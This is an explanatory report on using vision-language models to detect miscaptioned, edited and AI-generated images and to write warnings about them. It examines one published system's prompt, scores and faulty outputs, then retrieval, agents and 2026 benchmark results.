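# Fact-checking explanations and warnings written by vision-language models, and their effect on beliefs

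## Misleading images and the warnings attached to them

A misleading image post is a picture and accompanying text, usually on social media, that together lead people to believe something false. Fact-checkers, journalists who specialise in testing public claims, trace the picture to its origin and publish what they find. Researchers now build systems that use a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text, for part of this work. The system gives the VLM the picture, its caption and evidence from the web, and the VLM writes a few sentences telling readers why the post is misleading.

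People may not find an accurate warning helpful, and even when they rate a warning as helpful, they may go on believing what they believed before.

### Three ways for a picture to mislead

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) sorts misleading images on the social network X into miscaptioned, edited and AI-generated ones.

A miscaptioned, or out-of-context, image is an authentic picture whose caption misstates what, where, when or whom it shows. *Out-of-context photos are a powerful low-tech form of misinformation* (Fazio, 2020) gives the example of a photograph of a ransacked grocery store that Turning Point USA, a conservative American group, posted with the caption "YUP! #SocialismSucks." The photograph was taken in Japan, where a major earthquake had emptied the shelves in 2011. Because the photograph was unaltered, a warning that called it fake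 would be wrong. A useful warning would give the true place and date and, in this case, mention the earthquake. *"Image, Tell me your story!"* (2024) breaks a picture's context into five such items, including its source, date and location.

Photographs are persuasive even when they provide no evidence for a claim. Fazio reports that people are more likely to believe a trivia statement such as "turtles are deaf" when a picture appears next to it. One likely reason is that a picture helps people recall related information more quickly, and they tend to take that ease as a sign of truth.

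An edited picture is a real photograph that somebody has altered. In January 2026 US security forces shot a protester, Alex Pretti, in Minneapolis, and a retired American general shared an AI-altered image of the shooting. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026), a study by the University of Westminster and the fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports that his post alone drew more than 9 million views. Because the shooting was real, a warning has to identify the alteration and describe what the original shows, or readers may come to doubt the event as well as the picture. Pictures can also be edited without AI. Press Gazette's *Politicians' claims rather than AI fakes* mentions doctored photographs of Rishi Sunak, none of them AI-generated, that Full Fact checked during a British election campaign.

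An AI-generated picture has no original. In February 2025 Elon Musk shared an image of a supposed "migrant mob" wielding axes in a Birmingham hospital. It received more than 1.7 million views, but no such incident took place. The warning on such a picture should tell readers that it is synthetic, what the evidence for that is, and whether anything like the scene occurred. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues studied 112 Full Fact articles on suspected AI content. The most common evidence, found in 68 cases, was a visual or audio glitch, such as a soldier with three hands. Watermarks gave the strongest evidence, but only 36 items had one.

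Edited and generated pictures can be hard to tell apart. Full Fact's *France protests* (2026) covers an image of protesters throwing fireworks at the foot of the Eiffel Tower. The image contains a SynthID watermark, an invisible mark that some AI tools embed in their output. The watermark shows that someone used OpenAI's tools to make or edit the image, but not which of the two they did. People also passed off footage from 2023 as showing the same protests, so a single news event can need quite different warnings.

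### How common each kind is

Miscaptioned images are still the largest group in the best recent count, and AI-generated ones are growing fastest. Chrysidis and colleagues collected about 66,000 pairs, each made up of an image post on X and a note users wrote about it, from January 2021 to January 2026. The images were miscaptioned in 60.2% of the pairs, edited in 23.3% and AI-generated in 16.3%. A keyword search and a VLM assigned the categories, and the researchers agreed with 91% to 95% of the image labels in a sample they checked by hand, depending on the category. The 16.3% probably understates the present share of AI-generated images, because the count pools five years in which AI-generated posts rose steadily.

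In *AMMeBa* (2024), a large survey of published fact checks, Dufour, Pathak and colleagues found that AI-generated images were extremely rare among fact-checked claims until 2023. Such images then increased quickly, at about the time an AI picture of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket went viral. False context was still more common than AI generation when data collection ended in late 2023.

Full Fact's own figures, published in October 2026, are higher. Confirmed or suspected AI content accounted for 24% of all its fact checks between January 2025 and March 2026, compared with 8% a year earlier. The fact-checkers concluded without reservation that AI was involved in only 33 of the 112 articles, and called it almost certain in another 13. The count includes 66 videos as well as 46 images. Fact-checkers choose claims that are spreading widely or might do harm, so Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues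 caution against treating their sample as a measure of everything online.

The share of fact-checking articles about AI content has also risen in the rest of Europe, though less steeply. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) collects monthly totals from a network of fact-checking organisations. EDMO (2025) reported that 205 of 1,486 articles (14%) were about AI content, a record at the time. After a dip in May 2026, the share rose back to 15% in June, according to EDMO's *Monthly Report no. 1* (2026), probably because of a craze for AI-generated clips of football fans at the World Cup. In July it reached 18% (253 of 1,397 articles), as Jornal Económico reported in *Desinformação criada com recurso à IA volta a aumentar* (2026).

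None of these numbers measures what an ordinary person sees in a day, and estimates of that kind are rare. *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups (2020)* sampled images from Indian political groups on WhatsApp and found that journalists could recognise about 10% of image shares as obvious misinformation. Old pictures out of context made up roughly 34% of the misleading images. The study predates the wide use of image generators, so I would not apply these figures to today.

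The most common kinds of misleading image aren't necessarily the ones that reach the most people. Chrysidis and colleagues looked at the 1% of posts with the most likes, reposts and replies each month. AI-generated images were over-represented among them by a factor of 1.56, while miscaptioned images were slightly under-represented, at 0.91.

### What a VLM does with a picture and a caption

A VLM converts each piece of the picture into numbers, in the same form it uses for the words of the caption and the instructions. It then produces text a fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of everything before it, based on patterns learned from a vast number of pictures and texts. This lets it describe a shop with empty shelves, read a sign on the wall, and often detect that the sign's language doesn't fit the caption.

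A photograph alone is usually not enough to establish when it was taken or who published it first. Unless someone supplies those facts, for instance by adding the results of a reverse image search (which finds pages where the picture appears), the model has to rely on what it learned in training, and it can state a guess as fluently as a fact.

It is hard to tell from a picture alone even whether it is synthetic. Chrysidis and colleagues gave three VLMs about 21,700 images from X, half of them AI-generated and half authentic, and asked for a one-word answer. The models were right 66% to 70% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%. GPT-5-mini caught 55% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 15% of the real ones. Gemma 3 caught 70% but wrongly flagged 31% of the real ones. As image generators improved, the share of AI images Gemma 3 caught fell from 82% for those from early 2023 to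 62% for those from late 2025. These are small or fast models from 2025. Stronger ones may well do better, but the fakes will also be harder to detect.

A published fact check does not guarantee that an AI model will answer correctly. Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content circulating online, and multiple models gave misinformation both before and after the charity had written about the fakes.

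### From evidence to reader

The supermarket photograph illustrates the steps between a post and a better-informed reader. The system first looks for evidence. A reverse image search, for example, might find a news page from 2011 with the same photograph and a caption about the earthquake. The system then uses this evidence to reach a verdict, in this case that the picture and caption together are misleading. Next, the VLM writes an explanation, such as "This photograph shows a shop in Japan after the 2011 earthquake. It has nothing to do with socialism." A person or another program checks each statement against the evidence, and the platform displays the text, perhaps under the post or over the picture. The final step is the effect on the reader, if there is one.

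An error at one step of this process affects the later steps. If the search returns the wrong page, the model can write a clear, well-sourced explanation of the wrong event, and a checker who consults only that page will approve it. Even a perfect explanation has no effect if the platform displays it after everyone has scrolled past the image.

A *label* is a short tag such as "false" or "AI-generated" that gives no reasons. An *explanation* is text on why the post misleads and, ideally, on what the picture really shows. A *warning* is either of these, seen together with the post. A *correction*, or debunking, comes after the reader has seen the false claim and is meant to undo a belief. The same two sentences about the Japanese shop can be a warning for someone seeing the post for the first time and a correction for someone who saw it the day before.

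### What it means for a warning to work

Researchers judge warnings by at least six outcomes, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

| Outcome | What a good result means |
|---|---|
| Correctness | The verdict is right, and the evidence supports every statement in the text |
| Rated helpfulness | Readers who score the warning give it high marks |
| Comprehension | Readers can explain what is wrong with the post and what the picture really shows |
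| Belief | Readers believe the false claim less than they otherwise would |
| Discernment | Readers get better at telling true items from false ones, instead of doubting everything |
| Sharing | Fewer people pass the misleading post on |

Correctness is the easiest of these to measure because it is the only one a researcher can assess without questioning or observing readers.

A correct warning label can still lead readers to a false belief. In January 2026, a viral AI-generated image appeared to show the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, being led away from a plane in US custody. Maduro wore different clothes in verified pictures, which was one clue that the image was fake. But he really was in US custody, and Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues class the post as only narrowly inaccurate. If a platform labelled the image "AI-generated" and said nothing more, a reader might wrongly conclude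 that the Americans never captured Maduro. Adding a sentence to explain that the picture is synthetic but the capture is real would probably prevent this.

### Why anyone wants to automate the writing

Professional fact-checkers publish relatively few articles. EDMO counted 1,397 for July 2026 from 30 organisations across the European Union and Norway, or about 45 a day. On X alone, users wrote about 1.8 million notes on posts they considered misleading between January 2021 and January 2026, or roughly a thousand a day.

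In 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also closed a large channel for professional checks in the United States by ending the programme there under which outside fact-checkers reviewed posts. It replaced the programme with Community Notes, a system modelled on X's, in which users propose notes and other users' ratings decide which ones appear. A Meta spokesperson said that an average of 240 notes were published a day, according to Mantzarlis (2026) in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians*. Mantzarlis collected 6,519 notes from the month before the 2026 midterm elections and found that many weren't fact checks, and often gave opinions or unnecessary context.

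Volunteers are also slow. On X, the median wait for a first note was 9.4 hours for a miscaptioned image and 11.7 hours for an AI-generated one, and a first note is a proposal that may never be published. The delay seems to matter for sharing. Chrysidis and colleagues cite the platform's internal tests from the pilot period, in which people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost a misleading post. A later analysis, after the full rollout, found no significant drop in engagement, probably because the notes arrived too late. A VLM can draft a note in seconds once it has the evidence, so most of the remaining delay would come from searching for that evidence and from any checks the platform requires.

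## A complete system, from image and caption to written warning

Delvecchio, Nguyen and Echizen (2025), in *Zero-Shot Warning Generation for Misinformative Multimodal Content*, describe a system that takes a picture and its caption, searches the web for evidence, judges whether the two belong together, and writes a paragraph for the reader. They published the prompt, the scoring rules and several full outputs, including some bad ones, so readers can follow a warning from start to finish.

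Delvecchio built this early system during an internship at Japan's National Institute of Informatics that ended in March 2024. It uses MiniGPT-4 to write the text, a 2023 research model that newer models have long since surpassed. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023, *MiniGPT-4*) made the model by joining an existing image encoder to an existing language model, Vicuna, and training only a single layer between them. A current VLM would write a better paragraph, but it would still depend on the same searches and prompt, where much of the trouble described below starts.

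The system handles only out-of-context images. The researchers trained and tested it on NewsCLIPpings, a dataset of news photographs and captions in which half of the captions are paired with a photograph from another story. A matching pair is called "pristine" and a mismatched one "falsified".

### Searching by picture and by caption

The system gathers evidence with two searches. It runs a reverse image search on the submitted picture and collects the captions and titles on the pages it finds, to compare with the submitted caption. It also runs an ordinary image search, using the submitted caption as the query, to find other pictures to compare with the submitted one.

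For these searches, Delvecchio and colleagues reused the results that Abdelnabi, Hasan and Fritz collected for *Open-Domain, Content-based, Multi-modal Fact-checking of Out-of-Context Images* (2021), with up to 20 results for each picture and up to 10 images for each caption. They then downloaded the web pages behind those results. Google's image-recognition service also labeled every picture with words for what it shows.

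Only the reverse search would be much use for the photograph of the Japanese supermarket. The caption search would probably turn up unrelated pictures, because the caption, "YUP! #SocialismSucks", contains nothing about shops, shelves or Japan.

### Five consistency scores

To compare two pictures or two sentences, the system first turns each into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers (768 for a picture). The networks that produce these lists give similar items similar lists. Cosine similarity then measures how closely two lists agree:

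cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With A = (3, 4) and B = (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, so the similarity is 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0 and opposite vectors score −1. The score depends only on direction, so doubling B to (8, 6) leaves it at 0.96.

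A search usually returns several items, many of them irrelevant, and the system has to combine them into one vector before it can compute a similarity. It does this with attention, as described in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Attention scores each retrieved item by how well it matches the submitted one, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average. If one of ten retrieved pictures is a near copy of the submitted picture, it might get a weight of 0.9, and the average will closely resemble that copy. The system then computes the cosine similarity between the submitted picture and the average.

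The system also uses the weights to choose which page to include in the prompt as evidence, taking the one behind the item with the largest weight. Since the weights always add up to 1, some item ranks highest even when every search result is irrelevant.

| Score | What the system compares |
|---|---|
| Images | The submitted picture with the pictures found by the caption search |
| Labels | The labels of the submitted picture with the labels of those pictures |
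| Captions | The submitted caption with the captions and titles found by the reverse image search |
| Pages | The retrieved web pages with one another |
| Pair | The submitted picture with the submitted caption |

The page score measures how closely the retrieved pages resemble each other. It doesn't use the submitted picture or caption, so several pages about the same wrong event would score high. A small trained network computes the pair score from a joint representation of the picture and caption, while all the other scores are cosine similarities. The joint representation comes from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, in the full version of the system and from MiniGPT-4 in the light version.

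### From the scores to a verdict

A small classifier rescales the scores, combines them in a weighted sum and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The verdict is "falsified" if that number reaches a threshold, normally 0.5, and "pristine" otherwise. Delvecchio and colleagues also tried the threshold at which the system misses false pairs as often as it flags true ones. That threshold was between 0.49 and 0.57, depending on the version, and made little difference to accuracy.

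The full model gave the right verdict on 87.04% of the 7,264 test pairs and the light model on 84.78%, where guessing would give 50%. Abdelnabi and colleagues had reached 84.7% with the same evidence. CLIP, fine-tuned to judge the picture and caption without web evidence, scored 66.1%. SNIFFER, a rival system from 2024, scored slightly higher than both versions, at 88.4%. The light model's advantage is that it took less than four hours to train on one graphics processor, because training adjusts only 5.2 million parameters and leaves MiniGPT-4 unchanged.

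The best model (87.04%) left out the label comparison, one of the five scores, but the light version kept it. These results are in Delvecchio's master's thesis on the same system, *Zero-Shot Warning Generation for Misinformative Multimodal Content Detection*.

The 87% accuracy overstates how reliable the system's warnings would be on a real platform if misleading posts are less common there than in the test set, where half the pairs are falsified. With the threshold set to balance the two kinds of error, the full model misclassified just under 15% of both the falsified and the genuine pairs in the validation data. If 100 of every 1,000 image posts were misleading, a system with those error rates would catch about 85 of them but also flag about 133 honest posts, so roughly six in ten of its warnings would be false alarms.

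Leaving the verdict to a trained classifier made sense at the time. In experiments for *MMIDR* (2024), gpt-3.5-turbo, then a standard ChatGPT model, was right in fewer than half of its verdicts on multimodal misinformation, even with evidence in the prompt. MiniGPT-v2, a successor to MiniGPT-4, did only slightly better.

### The prompt

After the classifier produces a verdict, MiniGPT-4 writes the explanation from a zero-shot prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives the standard definition of zero-shot prompting, in which the model gets an instruction in ordinary language and no demonstrations. A few-shot prompt would also include solved examples, here perhaps several image-caption pairs with good warnings written for them.

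Delvecchio and colleagues chose this method largely because they had no good warnings to train the model on. NewsCLIPpings records whether an image-caption pair is false but doesn't explain why. They also considered training the model on human ratings, which would have required a team of raters, and on ratings from a larger AI model, which might have introduced that model's errors.

The prompt consists of fixed wording with slots that the system fills for each pair.

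| Part of the prompt | Content |
|---|---|
| Role and task | "You are a tool for out-of-context detection", then a request for reasons why the picture and caption do or don't share a context |
| Image | The submitted picture |
| Caption | The submitted caption |
| Score | The classifier's number, presented as the likelihood that picture and caption share a context |
| Verdict | "Falsified" or "Pristine", after the words "thus the pair is" |
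| Web pages | Up to four pages, each with its title, its opening sentences (at most 400 characters) and a note on how the search found it |

The opening line assigns the model a part to play, which *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting methods, calls role prompting. The four pages are those with the highest weight in the image, label, caption and page comparisons. If the same page has the highest weight in two comparisons, it appears only once.

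MiniGPT-4 therefore receives very little of the evidence. The searches can return up to 30 results for a pair, but the prompt includes at most 1,600 characters (about 250 words) of page text. A news story usually gives the main facts in its first 400 characters, but an encyclopaedia article may give only a definition, and a caption halfway down a long page will be left out.

The prompt also gives MiniGPT-4 the verdict before asking it for reasons. The model receives only the final number, not the separate consistency scores that led to the verdict. Its explanation is a justification written afterwards by a different model, and may have nothing to do with why the classifier flagged the pair. The published prompt also contains no instruction to keep to the evidence, to admit when the pages are irrelevant, or to write briefly for a general reader.

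### The written output

Each published output begins with CONTEXT if the verdict is "pristine" or WARNING if it is "falsified". The published prompt contains no request for these words, so a program probably adds them. Links to the selected web pages accompany the text.

The texts are more than 100 words each, and this model may make more errors when it writes at length. Zhu and colleagues asked MiniGPT-4 to describe pictures at two lengths and measured how often it named objects that weren't there. The rate was 7.2% in descriptions of about 29 words and 9.6% in descriptions of about 175 words.

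One of the warnings that Delvecchio and colleagues count as a success is for a photograph whose caption names the Indian environment minister, a Chinese climate adviser and representatives of South Africa and Brazil at a meeting in Delhi. The photograph shows something else, and the system correctly flagged the pair. According to the warning, the two don't match because the caption is about ministers meeting and the picture only shows some people in a conference room, but a meeting of ministers usually looks like that. The warning also calls the picture generic. One of the two links leads to the *Guardian*'s coverage of the climate conference in Doha, which may well be where the photograph came from, but the warning doesn't mention Doha. It tells the reader that the pair is false without giving a usable account of what the picture shows.

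One example in the thesis pairs a photograph of Donald Trump and Ben Carson at a Republican debate in September 2015 with an accurate caption. The verdict was right, but the generated text uses articles about other debates as evidence for this one, despite the different dates. Much of the text describes how the search found each page, such as by "high label similarity", a phrase that means nothing to a reader and probably comes from the retrieval notes in the prompt. The text breaks off while introducing a third piece of evidence.

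### A score with two meanings

Delvecchio and colleagues describe the classifier's score inconsistently. In their description of the method, a high score means that the pair is falsified, but the prompt presents the same score as the likelihood that the picture and caption belong together. If a programmer followed the published rules exactly, a falsified pair with a score of 0.95 would yield a prompt stating that the picture and caption share a context with likelihood 0.95 and are "thus" falsified.

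The published outputs don't follow that rule. A photograph of volunteers in Cornwall observing a minute's silence, paired with its true caption, has a stated likelihood of 0.852 and the verdict "pristine", so a high number in these texts means authentic. The most likely explanation is that the researchers reversed the score (taking 1 minus the classifier's output) before putting it into the prompt, and left this step out of the paper. The rule in the method section may have been carried over from Abdelnabi and colleagues, whose system produces a "falsified probability".

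Anyone who rebuilds the system has to resolve this first, because otherwise half the prompt contradicts the other half. A smaller problem, for readers, is that the texts give the likelihood to sixteen decimal places, which is more precision than a classifier with a 13% error rate can justify.

### The right verdict with an invented reason

One test caption states that at least 23 "of the victims" came from five countries, including Britain and Belgium. MiniGPT-4 describes the picture as showing an elderly person with a cane. The system correctly judged the pair to be false, but its warning describes the caption as being about the home front during the Second World War.

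The caption is actually about child abuse. Rappler, a Philippine news site, covered the case in March 2014, when US officials announced the arrest of 14 men over a child pornography ring. The ring had at least 251 victims, 228 in the United States and 23 in the five countries the caption lists.

The error began with the search. The caption doesn't mention what the people were victims of, and the BBC story it came from was not among the results. The system still had to select its top pages, and it chose Wikipedia articles on the home front and the Hawker Hurricane, a wartime fighter plane, a BBC page filed under China, and an article from the business magazine *Entrepreneur*. MiniGPT-4 was given the openings of these pages as evidence and a verdict to justify, and produced a story that fitted them. It added that the picture came from a stock photo website, although none of the four links leads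 to one, and that the caption summarised information from Wikipedia.

This warning would count as a success in a test that scores only verdicts. A more capable model might have detected that a fighter plane is irrelevant to the caption, especially if the prompt had allowed it to report a failed search. But even that model could not have identified the real story from these four pages.

### A false pair passed as authentic

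In the other failure, the verdict itself was wrong. The caption reads "Pope Francis kisses a young child with Down syndrome in Rome", but the photograph shows the Pope with a different child, who did not have Down syndrome. The system judged the pair authentic, with a stated likelihood of 0.995.

The search results didn't include the submitted photograph. The evidence did include an article about Peter Lombardi, a 12-year-old from Ohio who travelled to Rome, met the Pope and rode in the popemobile with him, and a picture of the child whom the caption really describes. Every score in the system measures resemblance, and the photograph, caption and article were similar because each featured the Pope and a child. The fact that mattered was the child's identity, and a general likeness between two pictures is weak evidence of that.

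MiniGPT-4 then wrote a justification for the mistake. The text, marked CONTEXT, describes the picture as showing a child with Down syndrome and cites the article as support. It also describes the caption as being about a child's wish to meet the Pope coming true, but that detail comes from the article's headline and appears nowhere in the caption.

In the thesis, Delvecchio calls this kind of error "dangerous" because the explanation supports a false story, but argues that the linked evidence can limit the damage. A person who opened the link and compared the two children would see that they differ. That is true, but the explanation gives readers no reason to check. Someone who doubted the photograph would then have a news article, a name and a figure of 99.5% in favour of the false caption, and would be worse off than with no explanation. The explanation also attributes a medical condition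 to a real child who doesn't have it.

### What twenty people thought of the warnings

Delvecchio and colleagues had 20 people rate the outputs for 100 randomly chosen test pairs, with each person rating five. The raters scored each output from 0 to 5 for informativeness, defined as its relevance and correctness, considering both the text and the links. After the fifth output, they rated the system's overall quality on the same scale. The averages were 3.5 for informativeness and 4 for overall quality.

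It is hard to conclude much from these numbers. The overall score is based on 20 ratings, and each output had only one rater, so we can't tell whether two people would have agreed. The sample also mixed true pairs with false ones, and the researchers attribute the high scores to the true pairs, which are easy to explain once the search has found the right page. They give no separate average for warnings. If half of the outputs were for true pairs and averaged 4.5, the other half would have averaged only 2.5.

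The raters had no reference explanations to compare the outputs with, because none existed. A rater who didn't already know about the child abuse case would have had to research it to discover that the Second World War had nothing to do with the caption. A score for "correctness" may therefore partly reflect how plausible the text sounded. The two rating scales follow *Human evaluation of automatically generated text* (2021), a guide by van der Lee and colleagues, who found little agreement on how to do such evaluations.

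The study also had no comparison text, such as a bare label, a note by a human fact-checker or the links alone, so the 3.5 doesn't show whether MiniGPT-4's paragraph added anything. The links alone would have been a strong baseline. In a study by Abdelnabi and colleagues, eight people who saw 100 image-caption pairs with the retrieved evidence and no explanation judged 81% of the pairs correctly on average. In an earlier study of the same dataset, people without the evidence judged about 66% correctly.

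The paper's abstract lists "enhancing user comprehension" among the system's benefits, but the researchers didn't measure comprehension or ask whether anyone believed the captions less after reading the warnings. A simple test would have been to ask readers what was wrong with each pair and what the picture and caption were really about. A reader who trusted the warning about the 23 victims would have known that the pair was false but placed the victims in the wrong century.

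## Gathering evidence about an image and reaching a verdict

The worst warnings from Delvecchio and colleagues' system began with a bad search. Before a model writes anything, its designers must decide what evidence it gets besides the post, how it selects the relevant parts, and which verdicts it can give. The simplest systems give the VLM only the picture and caption. Others add a reverse image search and filter the results, and the newest let the model keep searching until it has enough evidence to reach a verdict.

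### The picture and caption alone

Without a search, a VLM can catch a caption that clashes with the picture but often misses a plausible one. In *E2LVLM*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2-VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on NewsCLIPpings, the dataset of news photographs with matched and mismatched captions. The model judged 69.1% of the pairs correctly, recognising 83.9% of the genuine pairs but only 54.4% of the mismatched ones. *Interpretable Detection of Out-of-Context Misinformation with Neural-Symbolic-Enhanced Large Multimodal Model* (2023) lists accuracies between 50.7% and 68.2% for earlier methods that didn't use web evidence.

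Newer models give better verdicts but still rarely support them with enough evidence. In *EviScene*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,527 images without captions and asked whether the facts supported the scene in each. From the image alone, GPT-5.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 75.9% (the average of its success rates on true and false scenes), but only 3.7% of its answers combined a right verdict with enough evidence to justify it. A warning based on the other answers could alert readers to a problem but would lack good evidence of what the problem was.

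### What a reverse image search adds

A reverse image search can show that a picture is older than the event in its caption. If a news page from 2011 carries the supermarket photograph, the photograph can't show last week's shortages. Fact-checkers used reverse image search for 67% of the test claims in AVerImaTeC, a benchmark of real image posts that Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*.

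Retrieved text also helps a model without special training. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL text from a reverse search, its accuracy rose from 69.1% to 76.7%, and the share of mismatched pairs it caught rose from 54.4% to 68.0%.

Finding that a photograph doesn't match its caption doesn't establish where the photograph came from. If a search finds the same photograph with a different caption, at least one of the captions is probably wrong, but the second page may also have copied the photograph from elsewhere and misdescribed it. The oldest copy a search engine has indexed may not be the first one published. To tell readers what a photograph shows, a system needs a page that ties that exact photograph to a place and date, ideally from the photographer or the news agency that distributed it. Without such a page, the warning should say that the caption doesn't fit and the origin is unknown.

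Search engines also return pictures that merely look similar, or that show the same person on another day. A prompt in *RW-Post* (2026) therefore has the model compare the posted picture with the retrieved one and classify how they are related before it uses the result. The options include "Same Event, Different Content", for two pictures taken from different angles or at different moments, and "No Close Relationship". The model looks for signs of tampering only if the pictures are related, and it does so partly by comparing them.

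Sometimes the search finds no page, or finds one that the program can't read. One search engine may return nothing for a picture that another finds easily, so Cao and colleagues recommend using several. The team that won their competition noticed that many of the stored web pages were empty, often because of login walls, or contained only menus and cookie notices. The team loaded the pages in an automated browser and recovered 24.4% more text about the captions and 15.7% more about the pictures.

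### Choosing and rewriting the text

A search can return a dozen or more captions and headlines, most of them useless. E2LVLM gives Qwen2-VL the picture and all the retrieved text, and the model picks the item that best fits the picture. It then rewrites that item, which is often a fragment, as a coherent sentence. A version of Qwen2-VL that Wu and colleagues trained on NewsCLIPpings compares the sentence with the post's caption and gives a verdict and an explanation.

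They added the parts one at a time to measure what each contributes.

| Version of the system | All pairs | Mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, without retrieved text | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| With all the retrieved text | 83.0% | 77.1% |
| With only the best item | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| With the best item rewritten | 88.5% | 87.7% |
| Also trained on explanations | 89.9% | 90.3% |

Choosing the best item improved accuracy by 4.7 points, while rewriting it added only 0.8. Keeping two or three items instead of one made the results worse, because the extra items were often irrelevant.

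Relying on one piece of evidence is risky outside the benchmark, because if the model picks a page about the wrong event, there is no second source to check it against. The model also writes the rewritten sentence itself and may add details that aren't on the page, so anyone checking the warning should compare that sentence with the original page. When the search returns no text, E2LVLM has Qwen2-VL describe the picture and uses the description in place of the evidence. The description can reveal an obvious mismatch with the caption, but it contains no information from outside the picture, so it can't establish where the picture came from.

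### Why NewsCLIPpings scores don't carry over

*NewsCLIPpings* (Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach, 2021) introduced a dataset of photographs and captions from the BBC, the *Guardian*, *USA Today* and the *Washington Post*. To make a false pair, a program keeps a genuine caption and replaces its photograph with a similar one from another story, chosen by CLIP or a comparable model. This produced tens of thousands of examples with little effort. But the photograph and caption in every false pair are both genuine, and nobody wrote the caption to deceive.

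In *Similarity over Factuality*, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) showed that the test requires little fact-checking. They computed six similarity scores among the picture, the caption, the best retrieved picture and the best retrieved text, and gave the scores to simple classifiers. One classifier, a small neural network, reached 90.0%, about the same as E2LVLM. With only the similarity between picture and caption, and no web evidence, it reached 80.7%. Another classifier remained accurate when trained on just 710 examples.

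The shortcut works because the four news organisations are so prominent online. A search with a genuine caption often brings up the photograph published with it, and a search with the photograph brings up the caption. The classifier can learn to label a pair genuine if the search finds something nearly identical, and false otherwise.

That rule is unreliable on social media. A viral photograph with a false caption may appear on many pages with the same caption, so the evidence will resemble the post. A genuine photograph taken an hour ago may have no match anywhere.

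E2LVLM's accuracy falls from 89.9% on NewsCLIPpings to 74.4% on VERITE, a set of 1,000 image-caption pairs drawn from fact-checking websites. The VERITE figure excludes the 338 pairs whose captions contain a false detail, such as the wrong person, date or place. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that similarity-based models do worse on such captions, because changing one name in a caption barely affects its similarity scores.

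Training on more kinds of deception may help. Yan, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *TRUST-VL*, trained one model on false text, manipulated pictures and mismatched image-text pairs, using 198,000 examples with worked reasoning. It outperformed earlier models, including on datasets it had not been trained on.

### Letting an agent search repeatedly

An agent is a model that writes a short piece of reasoning, calls a tool, reads the result and then chooses its next step. Wang and colleagues' EviScene agent can take up to 24 steps. It can enlarge part of the picture, read a sign, search by text or image, open a web page, and compare the picture with one it has found. If a page identifies the building in the background, the agent can go back to the picture and check whether the sign above the door fits that building.

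This matters when the first result is related to the image but doesn't confirm what it shows. One test image shows a museum opening, but the records document only a stage of the museum's construction. A single search would return many pages about the museum, and a system that didn't check them closely might treat them as confirmation, so the agent has to find out whether the opening took place.

Repeated searching improved the evidence far more than the verdicts. GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy rose only from 75.9% to 78.1%, but the share of its answers with both a correct verdict and sufficient evidence rose from 3.7% to 50.5%. About a third of its correct verdicts still lacked adequate support. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task, did slightly better on both measures (79.1% and 52.3%). Its share of correct verdicts with sufficient evidence fell to 35.9%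 without web search and to 40.0% without image retrieval. Gemini 3.7 Flash graded the answers and had also helped train Qwen3.5-9B, so the two-point lead over GPT-5.5 is weak evidence that the smaller model is better.

Agents also search better with instructions from professionals. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chen, He and Li (2026) turned the guidelines published by the fact-checking team at the news agency AFP into short procedures and gave them to DEFAME, a 2025 agent that checks both text and images. On 199 claims, some with pictures, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 60.1% with GPT-4o and from 56.4% to 62.9% with a newer Qwen model. In a separate test on text claims, most of the gain came from using the procedures during the search, and giving GPT-4o the raw guidelines helped by only 0.4 points.

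The procedures can also make an agent too strict. Asked whether 52% of Nigerians lived in cities in 2020, the agent found an estimate of 53.5% for 2022 and a presidential speech giving 52%. It concluded that there wasn't enough evidence, although the reference answer was that the claim is true.

### The best results on real claims in 2026

The AVerImaTeC competition is the stricter of two recent tests on real image claims. Its 352 test claims come from published fact checks, and a verdict counts only if the system has also found enough of the evidence that human annotators recorded. The organisers excluded fact-checking websites and anything published after the claim from the evidence they supplied. The winning team, HUMANE, scored 54.6%, compared with 11.4% for the organisers' baseline. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026) describes the third-placed system, which scored 34.7% with only one question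 to the model per claim and one reverse image search per picture.

In the test, 78% of the claims are false, so a program that always answered "refuted" would get that share of the verdicts right. The test is hard because it also requires evidence, but the automatic grading of that evidence is rough. The automatic scores correlated at only about 0.3 with human ratings of how fully the evidence covered the reference, while two human raters' scores correlated with each other at about 0.5.

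The other test, by Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026), in *VeriTaS*, adds 1,000 claims every quarter from professional fact-checkers in dozens of languages. A system rates each claim from −1 (false or misleading) to +1 (sound), with 0 meaning that it can't tell. The score is the mean squared error, so a complete reversal costs 4 points and answering 0 to everything costs at most 1 point per claim. These are some of the results for claims with images from the first quarter of 2026, where lower is better:

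| System | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.451 | 0.134 |
| DEFAME with Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | 0.157 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.553 | 0.250 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.644 | 0.271 |
| GPT-4o | 1.050 | 1.141 |

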